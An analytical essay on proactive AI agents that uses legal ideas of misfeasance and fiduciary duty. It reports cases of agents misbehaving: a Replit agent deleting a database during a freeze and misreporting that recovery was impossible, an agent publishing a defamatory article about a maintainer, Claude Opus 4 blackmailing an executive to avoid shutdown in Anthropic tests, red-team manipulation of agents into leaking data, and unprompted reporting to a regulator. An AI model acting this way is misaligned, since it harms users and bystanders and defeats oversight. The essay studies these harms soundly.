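# Ethical safeguards for AI conversational agents that act on their own initiative

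## Agents that speak or act first, and what misfeasance means

A conversational agent is an AI system that people deal with in ordinary language. Many can also use tools to send email, edit a calendar, search a database or fill in a web form. Most wait for a request, but some now speak or act without one, and their makers advertise this ability. Such an agent can cause harm while doing the kind of work people gave it, which makes the harm easy to miss during design and hard to name afterwards.

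Suppose an assistant has access to a consultant's diary and email. On Monday morning it notices that two entries overlap on Thursday at three o'clock: a client review and an appointment at her son's school, which the school moved over the weekend. She hasn't asked the assistant to do anything. It could say nothing for now, ask her whether somebody else could go to the school, or show her a draft message to the client proposing Friday, which she can delete. It could also cancel the client meeting and tell her afterwards.

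*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on such agents, calls the four modes silent, ask, assist and act. A silent agent does nothing visible but can keep observing, so it can still use the other modes later. An agent asks when it seeks a goal, a fact, a preference or a permission. It assists when it offers something the user can refuse, such as information, a suggestion or a draft. It acts when it uses a tool, commits resources or otherwise changes something in the world. The message to the client counts as assistance while it is in the consultant's drafts folder and as action once the assistant sends it.

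Each mode on the list has its own drawbacks, and Tang and colleagues reject the idea that the list is a scale of boldness with questions near the harmless end. A question takes up the user's attention. A suggestion shapes the user's choice and can breed overreliance, while an action saves effort but raises problems of permission, reversal and accountability. If the consultant is halfway through a presentation, a question about Thursday may disrupt her more than a silent correction to a room number would. Choosing well means weighing the expected benefit of each mode, including waiting, against its drawbacks.

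### Initiative and autonomy

Initiative is choosing to speak or act when no request or preset rule called for it. Autonomy is carrying out a task without human involvement along the way, whoever set the task. An assistant that writes "you have a clash on Thursday" and does nothing more has only taken the initiative. Now suppose a consultant asks it to find a date for a workshop with twelve people, and over two days it sends forty messages, compares the replies and books a room, all unsupervised. The assistant has acted with a good deal of autonomy, but the consultant took the initiative by setting the task.

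*Position: Knowing Isn't Understanding* (Kaur, Lyu and Shah, 2026) instead treats the sustained pursuit of a goal as a form of proactivity, alongside "anticipatory" systems, which predict a user's next need, and "mixed-initiative" systems, which regulate whether the person or the machine should contribute next. This view has some merit, because a long task gives an agent many chances to take up a matter nobody raised. While booking the workshop, for example, the assistant could find that an invitee's contract is expiring and write to the personnel office about it. But that letter would be unrequested however long the task ran. Separating goal pursuit from proactivity lets a designer limit one without limiting the other, for instance by letting an assistant start conversations but never change an entry.

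Tang and colleagues define a "proactive service intervention" more exactly, using four conditions. The agent must introduce something that the current instruction did not entail: an occasion to help, a moment to start, a subgoal, a step to gather information, or a commitment to do something outside the conversation. It must have had an alternative, such as staying silent or just finishing the assigned task. It must choose the action based on its estimates of what the user wants, the current situation and what the action would lead to. Its objective must include a benefit that the user would endorse or a benefit to a task the user and agent share. Choosing how to word or search for something the user requested does not qualify.

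A preset timer fails this test even though it speaks first. The consultant's calendar chimes fifteen minutes before a meeting because she chose that time when she set the reminder, so the system has no decision left to make. Tang and colleagues also exclude alerts that a protocol requires the system to raise, because it cannot choose to stay silent.

Under this definition, whether an agent takes the initiative depends on what it has been told to do. If the consultant had once told the assistant to report every clash, Monday's warning would be compliance, even if it were worded identically. A reader therefore needs the agent's standing instructions, as well as a transcript of its messages, to tell whether it took the initiative.

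Usage in the field is looser. Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, complain that people often call simple reminders and recommendation systems proactive although their underlying mechanisms differ greatly. Part of the trouble is that a single errand can include both assigned work and initiative. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, describes an agent assigned to keep watching an internet bill, which might flag a price rise and look for a better deal. The user assigned the flagging, but whether the search for another deal counts as initiative depends on how she worded the assignment.

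The fourth condition suits a survey of helpful services better than a study of harm. It would exclude an agent that interrupts its user only to promote its maker's products, even though that agent speaks without being asked. The definition of initiative above therefore does not require a good purpose.

### How a language model comes to act unasked

A language model on its own turns input text into output text and does nothing between inputs. It can act unasked because an ordinary program runs in a loop around it. In the consultant's case, the school's email starts the loop. The program assembles a text from the new email, her standing instructions, notes saved from earlier sessions (the agent's memory) and a list of the available tools, then passes it to the model. The model's output may be a call to the calendar tool, in which case the program runs the call, adds the result to the text and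 passes it all back. The text now includes Thursday's two entries. The next output may be a question to the consultant, a draft, an instruction to cancel the meeting or a statement that nothing needs doing, and then the loop goes idle.

A clock can wake the same loop, say once an hour. This differs from a preset timer such as the consultant's reminder, which sets both the time and the content of the message. An hourly wake-up sets only when the agent looks, and leaves open whether it acts and how.

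The other ingredient is a goal that the user hasn't fully spelled out. An ordinary request such as "Keep my week manageable" leaves open whether client commitments take priority over school ones, so the model guesses from its training and whatever notes it has. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, describes the benefit of building a language model into a program, which can then complete tasks without explicit step-by-step instructions and could in theory receive a colleague's message, work out what the user might want to say and send the reply. The model can guess wrong at each of those steps.

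Memory can improve the guess, but an agent can take the initiative without it. Tang and colleagues point out that a warning about an immediate hazard may need no long-term memory, whereas a system that searches years of records only when told to remains reactive. Nor does an agent need elaborate planning, continuous sensing or tools to take the initiative. These make it better informed or more powerful, but a chat program with none of them can still volunteer bad advice.

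Writers sometimes say that such an agent acts "of its own volition". In this debate, the phrase need only refer to the process just described, in which an event or a clock triggered the loop, no instruction fixed the response, and the model's output determined which of several responses the agent made. Used this way, the phrase doesn't imply that the agent has desires or awareness, or settle whether it can be blamed. The agent acts "unasked" only in the sense that the consultant did not ask it to act, since somebody wrote the loop, chose the events that trigger it and connected it to her calendar.

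### Personal agents in use in late 2026

Two large companies now offer agents of this kind to the general public. OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese edition of the launch announcement, each Dot has its own cloud computer, can work around the clock, connects to more than 4,000 applications and learns the user's preferences from feedback. Individuals first needed a ChatGPT Pro subscription, which starts at $100. On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan worldwide. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, presents this step as part of a contest with Meta.

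OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (2026) promises that the agents will "find ways to help before you ask". In one example, which is close to the consultant's Thursday, a Dot spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps to rearrange shifts. In another, a Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. There, the agent notices and checks on its own initiative, but the user decides whether to request the refund. Similarly, Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that Plus users in the United States can complete purchases inside ChatGPT with their approval, and that Dots can sign in to websites through a password manager. Keverenge adds that Dots will soon have their own email addresses.

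Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026 for adults in the United States, who can message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". But much of what Muse does looks more like autonomy than initiative. The user shares a goal, and Muse makes a plan and advances the work by itself, opening a browser, filling out forms and negotiating on the user's behalf. *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Muse proceeds once authorised, and that a separate agent called Sentinel helps check that Muse does nothing online without the user's approval.

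Most of this comes from the agents' makers or early press reports, which are good evidence of how far the agents can intervene in a person's affairs but poor evidence of how well they judge when to intervene.

### Misfeasance, malfeasance and nonfeasance

Lawyers in the common-law tradition sort failures of duty under three related words, and the consultant's diary supplies a case of each.

Misfeasance means causing harm by improperly doing something one was permitted to do. For example, a consultant allows her AI assistant to rearrange her meetings. On Monday it cancels a client review so that she can go to her child's school, although her husband had agreed by phone on Sunday to go instead. The client, who already had doubts, takes the business elsewhere.

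Malfeasance is doing something wrongful in itself, which one had no right to do. For example, the assistant finds the client's password in an old email thread, logs in to the client's calendar and moves the meeting. The consultant could not have authorized this, and it would be wrong even if the new time suited everybody.

Nonfeasance is failing to act when there is a duty to act. The consultant had told the assistant to warn her of every clash. It detects this one but doesn't warn her, and she misses the meeting with her son's teacher. If she had not given that instruction, its silence might have been unhelpful, but it would not have breached a duty.

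The line between acting badly and failing to act is not sharp. Encyclopedia.com's *Misfeasance* (2018) gives the example of a janitor who cleans a restaurant's restroom and leaves the floor wet, so that someone may slip. The janitor could be said to have mopped badly or to have failed to dry the floor. The same publisher's entry on the graver wrong, *Malfeasance* (2018), notes that the distinctions have little effect on the law of civil wrongs. They matter more to a designer, because a remedy for one kind of failure can worsen another. An agent that speaks up less will make fewer clumsy interventions, but it will also fail to give more of the warnings it should. Blocking the assistant's access to other people's accounts would have prevented the password episode, but it would not have stopped the assistant from cancelling the client's meeting.

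Reference works also disagree on whether misfeasance must be wilful. USLegal's *Misfeasance Law and Legal Definition* describes it as "careless or accidental in nature" and classes deliberate wrongdoing as malfeasance. Justia's entry *misfeasance* gives examples of ordinary professional mistakes, such as a lawyer filing papers after a deadline, an accountant filling out a tax return wrongly, or a doctor writing the wrong dosage on a prescription. Merriam-Webster's entry *misfeasance* covers performing a lawful action in an improper manner "or with an improper or corrupt motive", so misfeasance can involve a bad motive but doesn't require one. Other definitions require the wrong to be wilful or intentional.

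The defendant's state of mind is central to misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong in English law. The leading case arose from the collapse of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International in 1991. Depositors who had lost money sued the Bank of England, which had licensed and supervised the failed bank. A statute protected the Bank of England from claims unless it had acted in bad faith, so alleging carelessness would not have been enough. In the House of Lords' *Three Rivers District Council* judgment (2001), which let the claim go to trial, Lord Hope set out what the depositors had to prove. A public officer must have done something unlawful, or unlawfully failed to do something, in the exercise of public power. The officer must have had the required state of mind and acted in bad faith. The claimants must have a sufficient interest to sue, and the act or omission must have caused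 their loss.

The depositors did not allege that officials had set out to hurt them. Lord Hope described two states of mind that suffice without that purpose. In one, the officer knows that the act is beyond his powers and will probably injure the claimant. In the other, he deliberately disregards a serious risk of loss from conduct he knows to be unlawful. Lawyers call this subjective recklessness because it depends on what the officer actually thought, not on what a careful person would have foreseen. An officer who does not honestly believe his conduct is lawful meets the requirement of bad faith.

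That test is hard to apply to software. Applying it to the cancelled meeting would require deciding whether the assistant knew or disregarded anything in Lord Hope's sense. The client's loss is the same either way, and so is most of the work of preventing another. Misfeasance here therefore has a wider meaning, close to Justia's. It means improperly performing a permitted kind of act and causing harm as a result, without assuming that the agent has intentions. Calling an agent's act misfeasance in this sense does not imply that a court would find anybody liable.

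"Misfeasance" has legal associations, but it fits the consultant's case better than "malfunction". The assistant read both entries correctly, the calendar tool worked, and the cancellation went to the right address, so an engineer might find no bug. "Unauthorised access" would also be wrong, because the consultant had given permission for this kind of act. The fault lies in how, when or for whom the agent acted. It might cancel with one curt line and offer no other date. It might cancel at half past two on Thursday, with the client already in a taxi, when the same message on Monday would have been considerate. Or it might move the meeting to suit a colleague whose diary it also manages, although it was acting on behalf of the consultant, its principal.

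Kaur and colleagues borrow a similar picture, the "inverted doughnut", from research on human employees. It has a core of prescribed duties where deviation is unwelcome, a surrounding zone where initiative is welcome because people can still correct mistakes, and an outer edge beyond which initiative exceeds the person's role. They call initiative past that edge overreach. For an agent, overreach means going further than the principal allowed, even if the result is correct. If the consultant wanted to approve every cancellation and the assistant cancelled the review without asking, it overreached, even if she would have made the same choice. Overreach within a permitted kind of work is also misfeasance if harm follows.

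Whether the consultant allowed the cancellation depends largely on how specifically her permission is described. She allowed the agent to manage the diary, which could include cancelling meetings, but perhaps she did not allow it to cancel meetings with clients. She may never have considered the question until Thursday.

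## Finding the harms in advice and office work

The consultant can leave that question open until Thursday, but the designer of her assistant has to answer it earlier. One way is to follow the agent through a task and ask at each step how it could cause harm even if every component works as intended. The agent infers a need, chooses an action it treats as permitted, and sends the result to somebody. If something blocks it, sometimes a person, it looks for another way. It also notices things that it doesn't mention. Failures have been documented at all of these steps, though they are better evidence that a failure can happen than of how often it does.

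One study, *Agents of Chaos* by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, documents many of these harms. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to break six agents, four running on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with an email account, a chat channel, stored memory and an unrestricted command line. The researchers counted at least ten significant security breaches and wrote up eleven cases, along with several attacks that the agents resisted. They were looking for counterexamples and did not try to estimate failure rates. OpenClaw, the open-source program that ran the agents, comes with safety advice against letting untrusted people talk to them, which the researchers ignored.

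A timer woke each agent every half hour, but the agents rarely started anything on their own, and people prompted most of what they did. The study therefore provides less evidence about initiative than about how an agent fills in the unspecified parts of a task.

### Needs, permissions and recipients

The researchers told one agent to check its email and respond when appropriate. It answered the same messages repeatedly because they had not specified when to stop. They revised the instruction for several days before finding one that worked, which was to reply only to unread mail.

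An agent can also misread how long a task should last, which is easy to forget when listing what it might misunderstand. A visitor with no authority over an agent called Ash asked it to write the time of its last check into a file and watch whether the file went out of date. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and announced that the set-up was complete. When the visitor asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed the problems, including wasted resources and processes that would be hard to kill. It then left both programs running and offered to build a bigger version. Ash understood that the visitor wanted monitoring but got the duration wrong.

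An agent can also understand its task and still exceed its permissions. In July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a live business database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was testing the agent and had put the project under a freeze meant to prevent any changes. The agent then told him that the database could not be rolled back, but Lemkin recovered the data himself. If he had believed the agent, the data might have been lost permanently.

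Lemkin also accused the agent of covering up bugs with invented data and reports, according to NDTV. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised a refund and an investigation. The company began separating development databases from live ones and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Much of the coverage focused on the agent's statement that it had panicked. The agent generated that statement afterwards in answer to a question, and it deserves no more trust than what the agent told Lemkin about the rollback.

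The deletion was misfeasance if the freeze only limited how the agent could use a permission it still held, because the agent then overreached within a permitted kind of work. If the freeze suspended the agent's permission to change things, the agent had no right to change the database, and the deletion was closer to malfeasance. Replit's remedy would prevent such a deletion in either case because it keeps the agent from reaching the live database.

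An assistant needs only an email account to send information to the wrong people. Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, imagine a lawyer who tells an assistant to circulate a brief for feedback. The assistant fails to recognise that only the in-house team should see the brief, and it sends confidential material outside the firm. The lawyer could have named the recipients, but people leave out such details when they talk to a colleague who knows the office. The example raises the question of how much an assistant should ask before it acts, because one that checked every recipient would save the lawyer little work.

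Shapira and colleagues produced real disclosures of this sort. They planted a social security number, bank details and medical information in the mailbox of an invented owner whose agent was Jarvis. When an outsider asked for the social security number, Jarvis refused, but when he asked for the email containing it, Jarvis sent the whole message unredacted. In another test, a researcher with no authority over a second agent, Ash, complained of a lost message, said time was short and asked for a list of recent mail. Ash returned 124 records and then, on request, the text of nine emails that had nothing to do with the researcher.

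Those disclosures were responses to requests, but Ash also made one unprompted when it published an account of its first week that named six researchers without their consent. When one of them objected, Ash offered to remove his name, which was a proportionate remedy. He rejected the offer and kept pressing. Ash then deleted names from its memory files, agreed to leave the server and stopped answering people who had no part in the quarrel. It agreed to stay only after its owner told it that the server was Ash's own and that it should remove anyone who wanted it gone. A designer who lists the disclosure as a possible harm should also list the agent's attempts to make amends, because they can do further damage.

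### Shortcuts and people in the way

Ash's most destructive act was resetting its whole email account to try to delete one message. A researcher had given it a fictional password in confidence and later asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting single messages, so it looked for alternatives, proposed the reset, asked her twice to confirm and then did it. Ash lost access to its mail, the owner had to reinstall the software by hand, and the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. The researcher had no authority to approve the destruction of the owner's set-up. She could have changed the password instead, but Ash never suggested it.

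Gabriel and colleagues give a purer example of a shortcut, in which an AI research assistant working under a strict time limit tried to rewrite the code that imposed the limit instead of finishing in time. In office work, the limit is often a person who can say no, which makes a shortcut around that person more dangerous.

Scott Shambaugh helps to maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun, which belonged to an OpenClaw agent, submitted a small change intended to make the library faster. Matplotlib requires a human to take part in new contributions, and Shambaugh had set this task aside for beginners to learn from. Willison (2026) recounts that Shambaugh closed the request and that the agent replied with a link to an article attacking him. The article, about 1,100 words long, accused him of prejudice. In a further post on 11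 February, *Two Hours of War*, crabby-rathbun (2026) listed its next steps, which included watching whether Shambaugh "doubles down" and collecting incidents to argue for the rights of AI contributors.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the incident using quotations attributed to him that an AI system had made up, and later withdrew the story and apologised. Shambaugh considers himself an unusually well-prepared target, because he recognised the author as software, had already removed his personal details from commercial databases, and had time to write a reply the same day.

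The agent's operator came forward anonymously later that month. According to The Decoder, the operator claimed not to have commissioned the article or read it before publication. The operator described the project as a social experiment with very little supervision. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack, the operator told it to act more professionally and left it running for another six days. The text file that set its personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right and not to be an asshole.

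Nobody can check this account, and Shambaugh treats it as one possibility among several. He estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. According to activity records, the article appeared eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of work that continued at regular intervals day and night. This is strong evidence of an automated process, but the operator could have started the attack with a single message without disturbing the pattern.

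Shambaugh argues that it matters little whether the operator or the agent chose the attack, since easy, untraceable defamation is alarming either way. He is right as a victim, but a designer needs different safeguards for the two cases. An operator who orders an attack is misusing a tool, and the safeguard is a model that refuses. If no one ordered it, the cause lies in ordinary permissions. The operator had told the agent to blog frequently about its work and to handle responses itself. Publishing an article about a rejected contribution falls within those instructions, so the attack counts as misfeasance. A model given a combative character description and a rejection can produce the reply such a character would write, without any spite.

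Laboratory tests had already produced threats against people. In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had 16 models from several developers act as email agents in invented companies. In one scenario, the model learned from emails that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the model few less harmful options, so the figure does not indicate how models would behave in a normal office. By September 2025, Anthropic reported that such behaviour had become rare in its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that model sometimes said that it seemed to be in a test, which makes the improvement harder to interpret. The improvement also protects only people who deal with the improved model, and the operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh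 switched between models from several providers.

### What an adviser owes

Sound advice can still turn out badly. Professionals are usually judged by what a reasonably careful practitioner would have done with the information available at the time, and a professional can meet that standard and still make an honest mistake. Lawyers, doctors and investment advisers often have a further duty as fiduciaries. They must put the interests of the people who rely on them first, because their position would make it easy to exploit those people.

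Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, proposes to hold conversational agents to this standard. The argument starts from their design. Companies give these agents a human manner that signals attentiveness and competence, people confide in them as they would in an adviser, and whoever invites that reliance should bear the duties that go with it. Erickson draws out three:

- Care for the user's best interest means acting in good faith. The agent may make honest mistakes, but it must not prolong a conversation for the sake of engagement when the conversation is harming the user.
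- Loyalty rules out profiting at the user's expense without consent. An agent whose maker takes money from payday lenders would have to disclose this when someone asks about small-business loans, or decline to advise.
- Confidentiality forbids sharing or selling what the user reveals without explicit permission, except in extraordinary circumstances such as a criminal investigation.

Erickson anticipates the objection that a tool, such as a hammer, cannot owe duties. He replies that hammers do not advise people across their whole lives, and that the duties could in any case fall on the companies that build and deploy the agents. The second reply is more convincing because it needs no claim about what software is. He answers the worry that the standard is unworkable by arguing that law firms and medical practices could have said the same. This argument holds for disclosure and privacy, which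 a company can build in, but is weaker for acting in a person's best interest. An agent may have to judge what the person wants from a few messages, while a lawyer typically spends time learning this.

Critics also fear that agents will be overprotective, for example by refusing to recommend a vape because vaping is unhealthy. Erickson would have the agent give the information with a warning and refuse only egregious requests. He suggests weighing how severe, likely and sudden the harm is, and whether it falls on other people, but he leaves the decision about when to refuse to case-by-case judgement.

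He leaves two deeper problems unanswered. An agent can be loyal only if it can tell whom it serves, but Shapira and colleagues found that their agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or forcefully. The duty of loyalty also protects only the client. Shambaugh was not a client, so even an agent completely loyal to its operator could have written the article. A fiduciary standard for agents that act in the world therefore needs a separate limit on what they may do to people who are not their clients.

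Each duty is harder to meet when nobody asked for the advice. Suppose the consultant's assistant has access to her bank account to pay bills, and it notices £20,000 earning no interest. The money is for a tax bill in January, which her accountant has mentioned to her but the assistant has never seen. The assistant recommends moving the money into an investment fund. She would gain £800 if the fund returned 4% over a year, but if it is down 10% when the bill arrives, she will be £2,000 short.

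A human adviser would have asked what the money was for before recommending anything, so the assistant has failed in its duty of care even if the fund rises. If the assistant's maker earns a commission on the fund, the recommendation also breaches the duty of loyalty unless she knows about the commission and agrees to it. Confidentiality is also at risk, because she may be sharing her screen with a client when the suggestion appears. The assistant could instead have told her privately all it knew, which was that the balance had earned nothing since May, and asked whether she had plans for the money.

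Gabriel and colleagues draw a similar line in medicine. When an anxious user describes symptoms, general health resources help, but a personal diagnosis or treatment plan can harm, because the system lacks the subtle signals available to a clinician. An assistant that volunteers advice has even less information. Suppose it sees that the consultant has bought antacids three weeks running and suggests a remedy for reflux. However much medical knowledge it has, it hasn't asked her any questions. It doesn't know that her arm also hurts, which she would probably have mentioned if she had raised the subject herself. Chest discomfort that feels like heartburn sometimes comes from the heart, so a plausible suggestion could delay her visit to a doctor.

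### When correct advice is disrespectful

All the harms described so far involve an error or a loss. *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?* (Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery, 2024) argues that an agent can wrong people without either. Developers commonly judge a model's output by whether it is helpful, honest and harmless. Those tests apply to a message's content, but what the message conveys also depends on the situation. A correct explanation of value-added tax helps a new freelancer, but giving it unprompted to the consultant, who trained as an accountant, suggests that she doesn't know her job.

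The argument rests partly on experiments showing that people apply social expectations to computers even though they know these are machines. In one, people rated a computer's performance more highly when the computer was present than when it was not. People have also found it rude when a self-checkout till publicly shamed them for scanning badly, or when a notification congratulated them on a minor achievement. Alberts and colleagues expect the problem to grow as systems take more initiative, because a system that starts conversations seems more like a social actor than one that waits.

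They then argue that respect requires an agent to affirm three things: a person's control over her own choices, her sense of being capable, and her sense that others take her seriously. They draw these from moral philosophy, patient care and psychological research on human needs, and derive duties from them, two of which directly concern unprompted help. An agent should not do something on the user's behalf without permission, and it should wait until someone requests extra help or explanation. They consider unnecessary help condescending and compare it with a familiar complaint of disabled adults, that people rush to assist them without asking. Small slights can also add up. A user who shrugs off one patronising reminder may resent the twentieth, especially if she has asked the agent to stop.

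The duty to wait, if applied strictly, would rule out proactive agents. Alberts and colleagues avoid this by offering the duties as prompts for thought rather than fixed rules, but this leaves the designer to decide when waiting is wrong. Their psychological evidence also comes largely from relationships between people, such as teachers and students or doctors and patients. It is reasonable to infer that a calendar assistant can, the way a teacher can, undermine someone's sense of competence, but they do not test this.

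Researchers also disagree about where the disrespect comes from. The philosopher Dina Babushkina holds that a robot can only transmit the attitudes of the people behind it. Alberts and colleagues reply that the makers of a language model cannot fully control what it generates, and that how users feel the system has treated them matters morally whatever anyone intended. Babushkina's view fits a case in which a company chose the patronising tone, while theirs fits one in which nobody did. In both cases, the designer has reason to treat a correct but demeaning message as a defect.

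### Why people credit lively agents with a will

How much weight people give an agent's unrequested opinion depends partly on what they take the agent to be. In *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 758 people in Malaysia, about 94% of them university students. Respondents read about personal dilemmas, such as ones over consent or religious belief, and imagined taking them to a chatbot. They then rated how human-like, lively, likeable and intelligent chatbots seemed, how far chatbots acted on their own intentions, and how capable they were of moral judgement.

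Of the traits people rated, liveliness was most strongly associated with how self-directed the chatbot seemed. Among people who gave similar ratings on the other traits, a difference of one standard deviation in liveliness was associated with a difference of 0.333 standard deviations in perceived self-direction, compared with 0.145 for human-likeness. Perceived self-direction was in turn associated with perceived moral capability, at 0.277. Multiplying 0.333 by 0.277 gives about 0.09, the part of the association between liveliness and moral capability that runs through self-direction. Once Liew and colleagues accounted for self-direction, neither liveliness nor human-likeness had a clear direct association with moral capability. Likeable and intelligent chatbots were rated as more morally capable, but these traits had almost no association with self-direction.

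These are small associations between answers to one questionnaire, and they cannot show that making an agent livelier causes people to trust its conscience. No one in the survey dealt with an agent that spoke first. The results also concern only whether people think a chatbot can judge right and wrong, not whether they think it has moral standing in the stricter sense, meaning that others owe it consideration for its own sake. Liew and colleagues left out the related question of whether people think chatbots have feelings.

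Still, the pattern gives designers a reason for caution. Alberts and colleagues expect cues such as speaking first and using a cheerful voice to make a system seem like an agent. If such cues give a suggestion more moral authority without improving it, an assistant that volunteers advice on how to treat a sick parent should be less animated than one that reads out the weather.

### Noticing a danger and staying quiet

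An agent should sometimes warn a user without being asked, even though the risks of condescension, bad guesses and misplaced authority are reasons for it to speak less. Suppose the consultant's notes record that she takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and she asks the assistant to add ibuprofen to her pharmacy order. Taking the two together raises the risk of serious bleeding. Because she has not asked for medical advice, an assistant with a strict duty to wait would place the order without comment, and a pharmacist who did the same would have failed her. The assistant can say in one sentence that the two medicines may be dangerous together and that she should check with a pharmacist first. Unlike in the antacid case, the assistant does not need to diagnose anything, and the danger follows from two facts it already has.

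Silence counts as nonfeasance only if the agent has a duty to speak, and Erickson's duty of care would create one. Agents have failed to speak up in practice. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, two agents agreed to remember all their conversations with a visitor and kept files on her that grew with every exchange. She then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, and after the tenth the mail server stopped working. Neither agent had told the owner about the growing burden. In another case, an agent called Flux mistook its own messages for those of a twin and began posting its source code publicly to compare. Another agent, Ash, was following the exchange and correctly identified the mistake, but did nothing about it.

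But one agent, Doug, read a summary of what another agent, Mira, had been doing and, unprompted, warned Mira that a researcher was trying the same manipulation on both of them. So these systems could raise an alarm, but they did so unreliably.

Evidence of fraud makes it harder to decide whether to speak up, because doing so can harm someone as badly as staying silent. Suppose an agent reconciles a firm's invoices and finds eleven payments to a supplier with no website. Each is just below the amount that requires a second signature, and all of them went to an account in the finance director's name. This could be theft, or the firm could be repaying a loan from the director that is recorded in board minutes the agent has never seen.

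In May 2025 Anthropic described a test in which Claude Opus 4 worked for an invented drug company, under instructions to act boldly on its values. When the model found signs of falsified trial data, it emailed the US drug regulator. Many people would praise an employee who did that if the data were false and patients were at risk. Later tests gave less reason to trust a model's judgement. In October 2025 Anthropic reported that in trials with Petri, an automated auditing tool, some models tried to report companies for plainly harmless conduct, such as putting sugar in sweets.

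Such errors matter more at scale. Suppose an agent checks 100,000 sets of accounts, of which 100 are fraudulent, and flags 90% of the fraudulent ones and only 1% of the honest ones. It raises 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about eleven of every twelve people it accuses are innocent. A human whistleblower usually knows one workplace well and risks a career by speaking, which discourages accusations based on weak evidence. An agent takes no such risk, and it applies the same threshold in every firm that installs it.

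People can also give an agent false evidence. A researcher posing as Ash's owner claimed there was an emergency, said a man with an invented name was threatening him, and asked Ash to spread the word. Ash emailed its whole contact list, and within minutes other participants were asking what was going on. Someone who wants to ruin a colleague could deceive an agent in the same way if it reports wrongdoing to outsiders on its own judgement.

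Failing to report fraud also harms people. In the same 100,000 accounts, an agent that never raises an alarm lets through the 90 frauds it could have caught and keeps processing the payments. The firm may also be unable to claim ignorance, because the agent's records could show that it matched the account to the director and carried on. The firm's owners, or staff whose pensions depend on it, could fairly ask why the agent told no one.

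Raising the matter inside the firm does much less harm if the agent is wrong. The agent can list the eleven payments for an auditor, name the account and ask whether a loan agreement exists, without accusing anyone. If the loan is real, the auditor can settle the question in ten minutes. But this works only if the agent has someone suitable to tell. If the finance director is the thief, an assistant set up to report only to the director must warn the thief, go over the director's head or say nothing.

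## Finding the harms in military use

An agent that works for a military staff also has to report to somebody, and most of the people it could harm never deal with it. It can do harm by giving advice that leads a commander to issue an order she would otherwise have rejected, or by acting without an order, for instance by sending a message, moving a drone or changing network settings. Requiring human approval for every action would prevent the agent from acting without an order, but it would not prevent the harm from bad advice, because a commander who has accepted the advice will approve the action.

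Suppose a brigade headquarters gives a language-model assistant to the major who runs its operations room. The assistant reads incoming reports, updates the map, drafts orders and can send instructions to drone crews and engineers. One evening it sends her an unprompted message saying that shelling a village crossroads that night would save more lives than it would take. The harm depends on how much the message influences her and on how good the advice is. Researchers have studied these two questions separately.

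### How far advice moves an officer

Most experiments on moral advice from machines use one brief encounter and a choice between two answers. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) instead followed 62 US military cadets, aged 19 on average, through three months of a course in strategic studies. They randomly assigned 41 cadets to a humanoid robot adviser and 21 to a human one. Both kinds of adviser did the same work in a simulated command centre, such as gathering intelligence, checking targets and analysing threats.

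Each cadet then answered a question about an imaginary war. Option 1 sacrificed all the soldiers to save all the civilians, option 5 sacrificed all the civilians to save all the soldiers, and the three options in between were mixtures. Total deaths fell along the scale from about six million at option 1 to four million at option 5, so the option with the fewest deaths was also the worst for civilians.

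The cadets chose three times, first without advice. Before the second choice, their adviser recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, which pointed to option 5. Before the third, the same adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths, which pointed to option 1.

| | Robot adviser | Human adviser | All cadets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took part | 41 | 21 | 62 |
| Changed their answer after the advice to minimise total deaths | 20 (49%) | 10 (48%) | 30 (48%) |
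| Of those, changed again after the advice to protect civilians | 18 (90%) | 10 (100%) | 28 (93%) |

The robot swayed as large a share of its cadets as the human did. But the groups were small, so the true difference could be 25 percentage points in either direction.

Of the 30 cadets who changed their answer after the first advice, 16 (53%) ended where they had begun and 14 ended somewhere else. Tossell and colleagues describe the 14 as having absorbed the new advice into a lasting change, but their other figures suggest that these cadets simply followed the most recent advice. In the whole sample, 19 cadets finished more protective of civilians than they had started and only one finished less so. At least 13 of the 14 therefore became more protective, as the advice they had just read recommended. Nobody questioned the cadets again later, so the study can't show how long the effect lasted.

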